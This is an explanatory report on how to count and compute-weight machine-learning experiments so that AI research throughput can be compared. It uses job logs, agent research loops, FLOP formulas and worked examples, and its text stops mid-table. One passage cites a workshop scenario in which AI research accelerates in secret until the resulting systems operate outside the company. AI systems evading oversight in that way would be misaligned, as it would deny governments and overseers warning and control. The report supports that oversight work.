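# Weighting Machine-Learning Experiment Counts by Compute to Compare Research Throughput

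## What experiment counts are for and why run size matters

An experiment count is the number of machine-learning experiments that a research group runs in a given period, often divided by the number of people who ran them. OpenAI published one in 2026 as a sign that AI systems are speeding up the development of better ones. A raw count gives every experiment the same weight. A weighted count gives some experiments more weight, for instance in proportion to the computing power they used. The choice matters because one experiment can use a hundred thousand times as much computing power as another, and a group can raise its raw count just by running smaller experiments.

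### From an idea to a main training run

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers by passing a lot of data through the network. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change to the network, the data or the training procedure will help, so they run experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay on whether AI could improve itself rapidly without more hardware, says the sceptics' case rests on this need for experiments, because "experiments take compute". The essay itself argues that thinking can replace computing power more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other fields would suggest.

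Suppose a researcher believes that a stricter filter for duplicate web pages would improve a language model. She writes the code and starts a training job on one chip for an hour, mostly to see whether it crashes. This is a *run*, one execution of a training or evaluation job with one configuration. She then trains a dozen small models, varying only how strict the filter is. These runs form a *sweep*, a set of runs that differ only in the values of a few settings. One value looks promising, so she trains two somewhat larger models, one with the filter and one without, and compares them. This is an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or changes one component to measure its effect. She repeats the ablation on bigger and bigger models, since a gain on a small model may vanish on a large one. If the gain survives close to *frontier scale*, the model size and training compute of the developer's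 largest current models, her colleagues may use the filter in the main training run that produces the company's next model.

An *experiment* is one or more runs that a researcher makes to answer one question, so her sweep of twelve runs was one experiment.

The real process has more steps than this. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of AI use inside the company, researchers also write evaluations to judge the models, build the infrastructure for testing at scale, and look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training; a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. But the rough pattern of many small tests followed by a few large ones matches what researchers described in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), for which the research organisation Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies.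 They said that small experiments are standard practice and that most bugs are found at small scale, before anyone attempts a larger run.

They also said that small experiments are usually limited by the time it takes to write the code, and large ones by computing power. They predicted that if coding became much faster, researchers could easily run many more small experiments. An AI system that writes code well should therefore increase the number of small runs first, whatever its effect on large ones. However, the sample was only five people, and the interviews date from March 2024, before today's coding agents existed.

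Three terms describe size. A *GPU-hour* is one accelerator chip allocated for one hour (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip used for most AI training). A chip that sits idle while a job holds it still adds to the total. A *FLOP* is one floating-point arithmetic operation, a unit of computation. A newer chip can perform more FLOP in the same hour. *R&D compute* is all the computation that a developer uses for research, excluding the final training run and serving users.

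OpenRSI, which turns open model-development work into test tasks for AI research agents, lists 18,432 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip for one attempt at a pre-training task. The models in that task grow from 550 million to about 2.5 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. The work would take about two years on one chip, or 18 hours on 1,024 chips.

### Why anyone counts experiments

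People are interested in research throughput, the amount of experimental work a group completes per unit of time, because they worry about a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help even more. Progress could then speed up faster than people outside the companies notice. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The participants disagreed widely about how likely runaway acceleration is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and that governments should prepare. In one scenario in the report, AI research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside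 the company.

Governments would like advance warning of that. They also have ordinary regulatory decisions to make. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists some: what companies should have to report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and how to set legal thresholds that keep up with the pace of automation. Governments have little information to go on. Toner and colleagues found that almost all information about the automation of AI research came from patchy, voluntary company releases, and that the transparency laws of the time did not focus on the subject.

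Developers need the measurement to apply their own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than a faster supply of compute or other inputs. In autumn 2026 the company said it might imminently meet the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on the public evidence.

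Outside evaluators have a harder time, even when a company gives them access. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR got deep access to the company and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In that situation, even a crude number has some value if the company is willing to publish it.

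Another advantage of experiments is that they leave records. A computing cluster's scheduler logs when a job started, how many chips it held and for how long. There is no comparable log for discoveries, which people often recognise only months later, after an idea has survived larger tests. OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off, saying that its figures on code and experiments are "relatively easy to measure, but can be hard to interpret".

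### Between inputs and outcomes

Experiment counts are hard to interpret partly because experiments are an intermediate step between the inputs to research, chiefly staff and compute, and its outcomes, better algorithms and better data. Researchers use the inputs to run experiments and then, with luck and judgment, use the results to make improvements. Chan and colleagues propose measuring outcomes directly, by the yearly reduction in the compute that developers need to reach a fixed score on a test. If this year's methods need half as much compute as last year's, compute efficiency has doubled.

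OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), instead lists research experiments under outputs, alongside lines of code and an index of model capability, with separate headings for inputs and process. This makes sense for describing a researcher's working day, in which a finished experiment is something produced. But it is too generous for judging whether AI progress is accelerating, because experiments that teach nobody anything use resources without advancing research.

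In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model of AI progress, automated coding makes a project faster at implementing experiments, while a separate skill, research taste, makes it better at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Progress depends on both, but as coding improves, further gains in it matter less and less because the limited supply of compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck. A raw count of experiments can include the extra ones that faster coding allows, but it doesn't measure taste. The count could even fall as taste improves, if better judgment lets researchers skip tests they would once have run.

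A rising count is also consistent with more than one scenario for the future of AI research. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario they name after Amdahl's law, the rule in computer science that speeding up one part of a system helps little once another part limits the overall speed. In this scenario, AI takes over writing code and running experiments, but humans still have to come up with new research programmes, and overall progress stays manageable. In their "explosion" scenario, AI takes over everything and progress compounds. The number of experiments could climb steeply in the early years of either scenario.

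### A thousand small runs against one large one

Differences in run size make raw experiment counts even harder to compare. In one month, a researcher might launch 1,000 runs of one GPU-hour each, with each run testing a separate small idea. A colleague at the same company might spend that month on a single ablation that uses 100,000 GPU-hours, or a thousand chips for a little over four days. The first researcher did 1,000 times as much by raw count, but the colleague did 100 times as much by compute. Both measures are calculated correctly, yet they disagree about the researchers' relative output by a factor of 100,000.

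The disagreement carries over to any claim about speed. Together the pair ran 1,001 experiments and used 101,000 GPU-hours. Here is what happens to the two totals if one thing changes the next month:

| Change in the second month | Raw count | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| The first researcher runs 2,000 one-hour runs | 2,001 (up 100%) | 102,000 (up 1%) |
| She runs 2,000 half-hour runs | 2,001 (up 100%) | 101,000 (no change) |
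| Her colleague runs two ablations of the same size | 1,002 (up 0.1%) | 201,000 (up 99%) |

In either of the first two cases, the company could use the raw count to claim that its research throughput had doubled, although in the second case it only split each small run in two. In the third case, the raw count hardly changes even though the company has doubled the most expensive part of its research.

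GPU-hours are not necessarily the better measure. A developer owns or rents a certain number of chips and tries to keep them busy, so total GPU-hours mostly track the size of the fleet. OpenAI's September account describes how the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026. Over the following week, the GPU allocation to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up about 85 percent of the loss, so the total hardly changed. Researchers were doing substantially different work, but total GPU-hours would not have shown it. Nor would the total show the effect of an AI assistant that helped people get more out of each hour, unless it also raised the number of hours.

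People already draw conclusions from unweighted experiment counts. On the forum LessWrong, *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) cited a nearly flat number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI as one reason to doubt METR's conclusions about Anthropic. A flat count could mean either that throughput has stalled or that each experiment has become larger.

Choosing a weight raises two questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is which weight best tracks what researchers learned. The 100,000-hour ablation might have settled whether a method works at the scale that matters, or it might have confirmed what everyone already expected from smaller tests. One of the 1,000 small runs may open a new line of work. One of Forethought's interviewees guessed that the value of experiments follows a power law, meaning that a small share of them accounts for most of the value. Those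 experiments are not necessarily the largest. The second question is how much the choice of weight changes an apparent speedup. Answering it is mostly arithmetic if a developer publishes the sizes of its experiments along with their number.

As of early December 2026, no government, standards body or AI developer has adopted a standard weighted count of experiments. OpenAI wrote in September that it hoped to help the field "move toward shared standards of measurement". Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for the automation of AI research, and Toner and colleagues list seven signs to watch for inside companies, but neither list includes a count of experiments, weighted or raw. The closest measure is the ratio of compute used for experiments designed mainly by humans to compute used for experiments designed mainly by AI, which Toner and colleagues give as an example under research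 spending. This ratio weights every experiment by its compute, but it would show how far a company trusts its AI systems to choose experiments, and it could stay the same while the total amount of research doubled.

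## What counts as one experiment

OpenAI published a ratio, "experiments per active experimenter", but defined neither term, and both have several reasonable definitions. The scheduler's job log, which also records how each job ended, is a useful starting point for seeing how much these definitions can differ.

### From a job log to a count

An analyst would first remove the jobs that crashed without a result. In *SAKURAONE*, Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) found that 16.9 percent of jobs failed in a project that built Japanese medical language models on a cluster of 800 H100 chips. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports 24 percent for a large research cluster, and *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports about 40 percent for two clusters that served language-model development. Removing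 failed jobs reduces the count much more than the compute, because they tend to crash early. They took 0.3 percent of GPU time in the Japanese project and 10 percent on the two language-model clusters.

Cancelled jobs are easy to mistake for failed ones. Researchers often don't know in advance how long a model needs to train, so they set a generous time limit and stop the job once the model stops improving. Cancelled jobs accounted for 73.5 percent of GPU time in the Japanese project. On the two language-model clusters, they were about 7 percent of jobs but over 60 percent of the compute. Some of these jobs had stalled, and owners had paused others to change a setting, but an analyst who counted only jobs marked "completed" would exclude most of the compute and probably many of the most important runs.

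The analyst then has to combine jobs that belong to the same run. If a machine breaks during a run, the scheduler or the researcher starts a new job from the last saved copy of the model, and the log shows two jobs for one run. This happens mostly to large runs. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019) describes a cluster where the scheduler retried failed jobs automatically, and jobs on more than four chips needed more retries.

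Debugging launches are harder to find, since a log rarely records a job's purpose. A common shortcut is to ignore very short jobs. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, counted only runs of at least five minutes as substantive. That works for their project, where the median run took two and a half hours. But some automated research loops train every model for exactly five minutes, so a slightly higher cut-off would exclude all their runs. Small jobs may also not be runs at all. In the Japanese project, many of them prepared datasets.

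This leaves a list of runs. Some repeat a configuration with a different random seed, to check that a result wasn't luck, so there are fewer configurations than runs. Configurations belong to sweeps and ablations, and several of those may address one question at different model sizes. Grouping them by question requires knowing what the researcher was trying to find out, which the analyst can learn only from notes or by asking.

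In an invented example, ten of a company's 40 researchers submitted 400 jobs in one week. Of these, 70 crashed, 40 were for debugging and 50 continued a run that was already in the log, which leaves 240 runs. The researchers tried 150 configurations once and 30 configurations three times each. These 180 configurations made up 12 sweeps of 12 configurations each and 18 ablations of two each. Ten of the ablations re-tested the result of a sweep on a larger model, so the company investigated 20 separate questions.

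| What the company counts | Total | Per researcher (40) | Per active experimenter (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted jobs | 400 | 10 | 40 |
| Runs with a result | 240 | 6 | 24 |
| Configurations | 180 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Sweeps and ablations | 30 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Questions | 20 | 0.5 | 2 |

The company could truthfully report anywhere from 0.5 to 40 experiments per person. If it only wants to measure growth, the level matters less as long as the ratio of jobs to questions stays fixed, because twice as many jobs would then mean twice as many questions. But AI agents are likely to change that ratio, for instance by running 30 configurations in a sweep where a person would have run 12.

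### Dividing by people

Companies divide by headcount because a larger staff would run more experiments anyway. The broadest denominator is everyone in the research organisation. OpenAI uses "researcher" in this sense elsewhere in the same account, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, some of whom may never launch a run. Counting only active experimenters leaves these people out, but requires deciding how many runs make a person active, and over what period.

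It also means that the denominator changes with the activity being measured. In the invented week, suppose five of the ten active people made 44 runs each and the other five made four each, for an average of 24. If the five light users go on holiday the next week, total runs fall from 240 to 220, but runs per active experimenter rise from 24 to 44. If instead nobody goes on holiday, and coding agents allow ten colleagues who had never run an experiment to make four runs each, the total rises to 280 but runs per active experimenter fall to 14. The published number would then drop by 42 percent even though AI had helped more people do experimental work.

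Dividing by all 40 researchers gives less extreme results, 5.5 runs each in the holiday week and 7 in the week with the newcomers, but these move in the same direction as the total. A company could also publish the total and both denominators, so readers could see whether a change came from the number of runs or the number of researchers.

Agents make it harder to measure experiments per person. An agent that submits jobs under its user's account can make one person appear to run hundreds of experiments. If it uses a shared account instead, its runs may raise the experiment count without adding anyone to the headcount.

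### A ten-week log from one agent

Safdar and Saadeldin put a single language-model agent in charge of a research problem for about ten weeks. The agent had to design an image-recognition network that could use attention, a mechanism for weighing parts of the data against each other, only between channels (the different features the network computes) and never between positions in the image. The agent proposed one change, edited the code, submitted a job and waited for the result. It kept the change if accuracy improved and otherwise reverted it. People wrote the brief, decided when to move to harder datasets and sometimes corrected the agent, but they didn't choose individual experiments.

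The agent submitted about 150 jobs, of which about 130 ran for five minutes or more, and tested about 100 hypotheses. These three numbers are unusually close because the agent could run only one experiment at a time and each experiment changed only one thing. Some hypotheses still took more than one job. For example, the job for the last hypothesis crashed at the start, so the agent fixed one line and resubmitted it.

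The runs differed much more in size. The project used about 2,400 GPU-hours, an average of roughly 18 per substantive run, but the median run took about 2.5 hours and the longest about six days. According to the paper, most of the compute went to long validation runs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

The paper reports GPU-hours only in aggregate, so the longest runs' share of compute has to be estimated. Jobs in the ImageNet phase used two chips each, so a six-day run would have taken about 288 GPU-hours, or 12 percent of the total. It was probably the project's one ImageNet training of 300 epochs (passes through the data). If so, each of the 18 ImageNet runs of 100 epochs would have taken about two days, or 96 GPU-hours. These 19 runs, about 15 percent of the substantive runs, would have used around 2,000 GPU-hours, or 84 percent of the compute. The other substantive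 runs would have averaged 3.5 GPU-hours each, which fits the reported median. If the 100-epoch runs took only a day and a half each, the 19 runs' share would be 66 percent. The shorter half of all runs could have used at most about 7 percent of the compute if each used one chip.

The accuracy gains weren't proportional to either the number of experiments or the compute they used. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the agent's first change raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, out of 26.9 for all its changes on that dataset. The whole ImageNet phase added 0.26 points. The first CIFAR-10 change makes up about 1 percent of a raw count, and an even smaller share when experiments are weighted by compute. However, gains on different datasets aren't directly comparable, and a small gain on ImageNet may be worth more than a large one on an easy test where the starting design was poor.

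The skew also appears outside single-agent projects. In the Japanese project, Konishi and colleagues found that jobs on 17 or more machines, each with eight chips, made up 3.3 percent of the count but used 73.3 percent of GPU time. Jobs on a single machine made up 76.9 percent of the count and used 1.8 percent of GPU time. They also found that medium-sized jobs became more frequent as the team moved from training on general medical data to fine-tuning for specific tasks. A team's count can therefore rise or fall because its project has reached another stage.

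### Loops that run hundreds of small trainings

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for a fixed time, keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better, and repeats. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, the improvements made a somewhat larger model train 11 percent faster.

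Others soon copied the idea. Red Hat (2026), a software company, left an agent running for about a day and cut the model's prediction error by 2.3 percent. SkyPilot, which makes a tool for launching jobs, gave an agent 16 chips for eight hours. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents work on three training tasks.

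| Loop | Runs | Changes kept | Training time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, in Kahn | 700 | 20 | fixed limit, 5 minutes by default |
| Red Hat | 198 | 29 | 5 minutes |
| SkyPilot | about 910 submitted, 700 with a valid result | not stated | 5 minutes |
| Ning and colleagues | 1,197 submitted, 637 with a valid result | 45 | varies by task; at most 10 minutes on eight chips in the largest |

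All four describe individual runs as experiments or trials, so their totals belong near the top of the invented company's table. SkyPilot's agent, for example, trained models of six widths at the same time to see which was best, and this single sweep added six to its total even though it answered only one question.

The amount of work done in a fixed five minutes depends on the chip. When Red Hat tried two generations of chip, the newer one completed 943 training steps in five minutes and the older one 384. Other loops use much bigger runs. The cloud company Modal had an agent run 113 experiments in 15 hours, using 238 GPU-hours. SkyPilot's agent submitted eight times as many experiments but had 16 chips for eight hours, which is only 128 GPU-hours.

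Loops like these reach such high counts because each additional run takes the agent almost no effort. A human researcher has to decide what to try, write the code, check on the job and interpret the result, and will usually skip a test that seems unlikely to be worth the trouble. SkyPilot's agent needed about 30 seconds to edit the code and another 30 to read the result and plan the next run. The language model cost about $9, or one cent per submission. When runs take so little effort, the number of chips becomes the main limit on the count, and the easiest way to get more runs out of the same chips is to make each run shorter.

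The rules people set for an agent affect its experiment count as much as its speed does. Safdar and Saadeldin allowed their agent only one job at a time because they wanted a clear result for each change. It submitted about two jobs a day, while SkyPilot's agent submitted more than a hundred an hour. In total, SkyPilot's agent submitted six times as many jobs as theirs but used about a nineteenth of the GPU-hours.

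Some of the extra runs were useful. SkyPilot estimates that a single chip would have needed about 72 hours to reach the same result, and the six-width sweep produced one of the largest improvements. But about three quarters of the total gain came from the first 200 or so runs, and the last 200 added almost nothing. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes a similar plateau. An agent working alone made 875 runs and stopped improving at an error of about 0.956, whereas a system that used a statistical model of earlier results to choose its next run reached 0.934.

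Ning and colleagues tried to count ideas as well as runs. They grouped trials whose written hypotheses used similar words, then calculated an effective number of ideas, exp(*H*), where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ is the share of trials in group *i*. If 200 trials fall evenly into 50 groups, the effective number is 50. If nearly all of them fall into one group, it is close to 1. They compared three ways of organising the agents on the same task, over 200 trials each:

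| Agents | Trials per hour | Effective ideas | Improvements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist | 2.26 | 61.9 | 14 |
| Ten with identical instructions | 16.79 | 41.1 | 10 |
| Ten specialists | 18.15 | 134.8 | 16 |

Ten identical agents ran seven times as many trials per hour as a single agent, but they covered fewer ideas over 200 trials. The specialist agents were only 8 percent faster than the identical ones but covered more than three times as many ideas. Of the single agent's 200 submissions, 35 were variations on one idea, and 32 of those crashed in preliminary checks.

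An idea count still does not measure progress. When the researchers hid the results of earlier trials from the specialist agents, the agents still produced 121.7 effective ideas but found only three improvements. Similar wording is also a crude test of whether two ideas are the same, and a stricter or looser threshold would change the count.

### More runs for the same question

A group can change its experiment count without changing its research question, most simply by splitting a run. A ten-hour training run can be one job or ten one-hour jobs that each continue from the last saved copy of the model. A researcher can also test the model inside the training job or in a separate evaluation job, which is a second run by the usual definition. Neither choice affects the answer to the research question, and there may be good practical reasons for both, such as a time limit on the cluster.

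Early stopping has a larger effect. Suppose a researcher wants to find the best learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model. She could train 12 models for eight hours each on one chip, using 96 GPU-hours. Or she could start 47 models, stop the worst 40 after an hour and train the other seven to the end. This also takes 96 GPU-hours (40 × 1 + 7 × 8), but the count is almost four times as high. If she has to resubmit the seven survivors to continue them, the log will contain 54 jobs. She is still asking one question, although she has tested more learning rates. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) reports that abandoning unpromising runs early made its agent up to 2.4 times as sample-efficient, so some of the increase in the count can reflect a real gain.

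Adaptive search, in which each result determines the next value to try, often lowers the count. If the same researcher tries a middle value first and then moves towards whichever side looks better, she might find a good learning rate in five full runs instead of 12. Her raw count and her compute would both fall by more than half. A raw count gives full weight to every run in a fixed grid, even though the extra runs may be largely redundant.

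Agents can also reject ideas before running anything. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) had agents propose several changes, compare them using a record of similar past attempts, and run only the most promising. In a separate test, a language model had to pick which of two changes had worked, and it was right 79.5 percent of the time when its repeated judgments agreed. Over 4,000 training runs, the method gave better final results than ordinary loops with the same number of runs. Those run counts leave out the ideas the agents rejected, because they never reached the job log.

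## Weighting by GPU-hours, operations or model size

An analyst who wants a month-long ablation to count for more than a five-minute test can weight each experiment by the chip time it used, the number of arithmetic operations it performed, or the number of parameters in the model it trained. The relative weight of two experiments can differ by a factor of hundreds depending on the measure.

### GPU-hours

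The scheduler's log records each job's GPU-hours, so the analyst can add them up over an experiment's runs without knowing anything about the model.

If the company owns several kinds of chip, their hours aren't equivalent. The usual fix is to convert them all into hours on a reference chip, in proportion to peak speed in FLOP per second. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, a dataset from a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives developers' compute in H100-equivalents for this reason. The correction can be large even over a few months. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's TPU accelerators by the chip company Broadcom rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, but their combined computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The average chip therefore went from about 2.1 H100-equivalents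 to 2.5, an increase that a plain count of chip-hours would miss.

Peak speed also depends on the number format. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates that chips run roughly ten times faster with 16-bit numbers on specialised circuits than with ordinary 32-bit numbers, so a conversion has to use chip speeds for the same format.

The log records allocated time, including idle hours, so measuring busy time requires monitoring the hardware separately. Even a busy chip rarely reaches the speed on its datasheet. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that this speed is a peak figure. *Utilisation* is the speed a job achieves divided by that peak. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a training run that achieves 4×10¹⁴ has a utilisation of about 40 percent.

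Suppose a job holds eight GPUs for ten hours, keeps them busy for eight of those hours, and runs at 40 percent of peak speed while they are busy. It used 80 GPU-hours counting allocated time, 64 counting only busy time, or 25.6 after converting busy time to hours at peak speed. Allocated time is probably the best measure of the burden on the cluster, because nobody else can use a GPU while a job holds it.

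### Operations

Counting operations avoids most of these conversions. For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the standard estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is the number of FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens (the words and fragments of words that the model processes). The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the same breakdown for language models.

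The analyst must decide which parameters to include in *N*. The 2020 paper left out the embedding layers, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also leaves them out, but includes the final layer, which turns the model's numbers into token predictions. The choice hardly matters for a large model. But in a small test model that represents each token with 1,000 numbers and has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final layer has 100 million parameters, possibly more than the rest of the model.

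The rule also leaves out the operations that compare each token with earlier ones, which increase with the length of the text. By the 2020 paper's formula, they equal all the other operations combined once the text is 12 times as long as the model's width (the number of values it uses to represent a token). For a model of width 2,048, this happens at about 25,000 tokens. At 131,000 tokens, the true total would be over six times what 6*ND gives. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) counts the operations for embeddings and attention directly and includes the code, so an analyst who knows the model's dimensions can do the same.

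Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, *N* should be the number of active parameters, meaning the shared parameters plus those of the experts that a token passes through. A model with 10 billion shared parameters and 64 experts of 1.5 billion each, four of which process each token, has 106 billion parameters but only 16 billion active ones. Using the total would overstate its training compute by a factor of 6.6. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training AI models, uses active parameters and adds a correction for the overhead of routing tokens to experts.

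The 6*ND rule undercounts the operations in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter for the forward pass that generates each token, 2 for another that checks it against a reference copy of the model, and 6 for ordinary training on it. The total is 10 FLOP, so 6*ND covers only 60 percent of the operations. If researchers train on one in ten of the answers they generate, generation takes 20 FLOP per parameter for every token used in training, more than three times the 6 FLOP for training.

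Generation takes an even larger share of chip time. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and each step reads the model's parameters from memory, so the arithmetic circuits are idle much of the time. If generation runs at a tenth of the speed of the other steps and researchers keep every answer, generation accounts for 20 percent of the operations but 71 percent of the GPU-hours. An operation count could therefore greatly understate a reinforcement-learning experiment's share of the cluster.

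### Model size and a worked example

Model size is the easiest weight to compute because it requires only the number of parameters. It comes closest to what people mean by an experiment "at scale", but it doesn't reflect how long the model trained.

In a hypothetical comparison, one run trains a dense 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, and another trains a dense 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. Both runs achieve 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second on each chip.

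| | Small run | Large run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parameters | 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 100 |
| Training tokens | 2×10¹⁰ | 10¹³ | 500 |
| FLOP (6*ND*) | 1.2×10²⁰ | 6×10²⁴ | 50,000 |
| GPU-hours | 83 | 4.2 million | 50,000 |

The small run takes 1.2×10²⁰ / 4×10¹⁴ = 300,000 seconds on one chip, or about 83 hours. The large one would take 10,000 chips about 17 days. The large run counts as 100 small runs when weighted by model size and 50,000 when weighted by computation.

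GPU-hours give the same weight as operations here only because both runs achieve the same speed per chip. If the chips in the large run spent more time exchanging data and each reached only 3×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the run would use 5.6 million GPU-hours for the same number of operations, and this inefficiency would raise its weight to 67,000 small runs.

Weighting by model size is least accurate for short jobs on large models. Training the finished 100-billion-parameter model on another 10 million tokens takes 6×10¹⁸ FLOP, a twentieth of the small run's compute. Its weight by model size is still 100 times the small run's, the same as for training the large model from scratch. This defect becomes serious as more research consists of modifying existing models. When researchers train from scratch and increase tokens in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so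 weighting by size is the same as weighting by the square root of compute.

### Why linear weights add up to total compute

GPU-hours and operations are both *linear compute weights*, meaning that an experiment with twice the compute gets twice the weight. Suppose a company runs *n* experiments in a quarter and experiment *i* uses *g*ᵢ GPU-hours. Its weight is *w*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ/*g*₀, where *g*₀ is the compute of whatever experiment the company chooses to count as 1. The weighted count is then

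*W* = Σ *w*ᵢ = (Σ *g*ᵢ)/*g*₀ = *G*/*g*₀,

where *G* is the total number of GPU-hours spent on experiments. The number of experiments, *n*, has dropped out, and so has the way the company divided its compute among them.

*G* itself depends on the hardware. If the company assigns *K* chips to research for *T* hours, and experiments occupy a share *u* of that time, then *G* = *KTu*. Between two quarters of equal length, the weighted count grows by

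*W*₂/*W*₁ = (*K*₂/*K*₁) × (*u*₂/*u*₁).

If a company doubles its research chips and keeps them busy for the same share of the time, the weighted count doubles, even if AI has not helped its researchers. With a fixed number of chips, AI can raise the count only by reducing idle time. A company whose chips are already in use 80 percent of the time could gain at most 25 percent, even if AI made its researchers ten times as productive.

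Weighting by operations leaves AI slightly more room to raise the total, because the formula also includes the average speed each chip achieves, which AI can increase by writing more efficient code. A cluster running at 40 percent of peak speed could in principle perform 2.5 times as many operations in the same hours, although no real workload reaches the peak.

A count that leaves out failed runs also rises when AI prevents crashes. But on the two language-model clusters where failed jobs used about 10 percent of GPU time, eliminating every failure would have raised the total by only 11 percent.

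Hardware growth is much larger than any of these effects. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If research kept a constant share of that power and the chips were used just as heavily, a linearly weighted count would also have grown around fourfold a year. Individual experiments are also likely to grow with the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. With this weighting, a team that ran one ablation a month, always at 1 percent of frontier training compute, would appear to speed up roughly fivefold a year.

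The weighted count still has some use, because a company with four times the compute can do more experimental work, and the count reflects that. AI may also have contributed indirectly, for instance by bringing in the revenue that paid for the chips. But a linearly weighted count is total experiment compute in different units, so it would be clearer to publish the compute itself. Chan and colleagues already propose the distribution of compute as a metric and consider it relatively straightforward for companies to track.

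### Large runs, waste and the efficiency paradox

Even as a measure of experimental work, a linear weight lets the largest runs dominate the total, as in the earlier example of 1,000 one-hour runs and a single 100,000-hour ablation. If the company credits each run when it finishes, monthly totals also depend on finish dates. If that ablation ended on 1 July instead of 30 June, 99 percent of the June output in the example would move to July. Crediting hours as the run uses them removes this problem, but the ablation still dominates the total.

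Linear weights also give wasteful runs more weight. If a researcher forgets to stop an eight-chip job and it runs for an extra 60 hours, it adds 480 GPU-hours to the total, nearly as much as six runs of the 1-billion-parameter model. Slow code increases GPU-hours but leaves 6*ND* unchanged. To save memory, some training code repeats the forward pass, which raises the operations that the chip performs from 6 to 8 per parameter per token. An analyst who reads the chip's own counters would therefore give that run a third more weight than one who uses the formula.

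The opposite problem is worse for anyone trying to detect AI acceleration. If AI reduces the compute an experiment needs, the experiment's weight falls. Suppose an AI agent rewrites the training code so that the 1-billion-parameter run takes 41.5 GPU-hours instead of 83. If the researchers respond by running twice as many experiments on the same chips, the weighted count does not change. If they run the same number as before and leave the freed chips idle, it falls by half. Either way, the count does not reflect that AI doubled the amount of research the company can do with its hardware.

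Gains of this size are realistic. doubleAI, a company that sells code optimisation, reports in *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) that its system Maxwell rewrote the software for running a DeepSeek language model on Nvidia's B200 chips and got three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source program, on the same hardware. With such software, an experiment that mostly generates samples at high volume would need about a third of the GPU-hours, and so would get about a third of the weight. Counting operations avoids the paradox in this case, since the model performs roughly the same arithmetic, but not when the improvement is to the training method. If a better data filter lets a model reach the same quality with half the tokens, *D* halves, and so does the operation count.

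### Fixing the weights to a reference year

Economists face a similar problem when they measure output in a country where prices are changing, and one of their solutions is to value everything at the prices of a base year. An analyst could do the same with experiments, by giving each one the GPU-hours it would have taken on the hardware and software of a fixed year. Here is the case of the rewritten training code again, for a company that uses all its chips:

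| | Before the rewrite | After |
|---|---|---|
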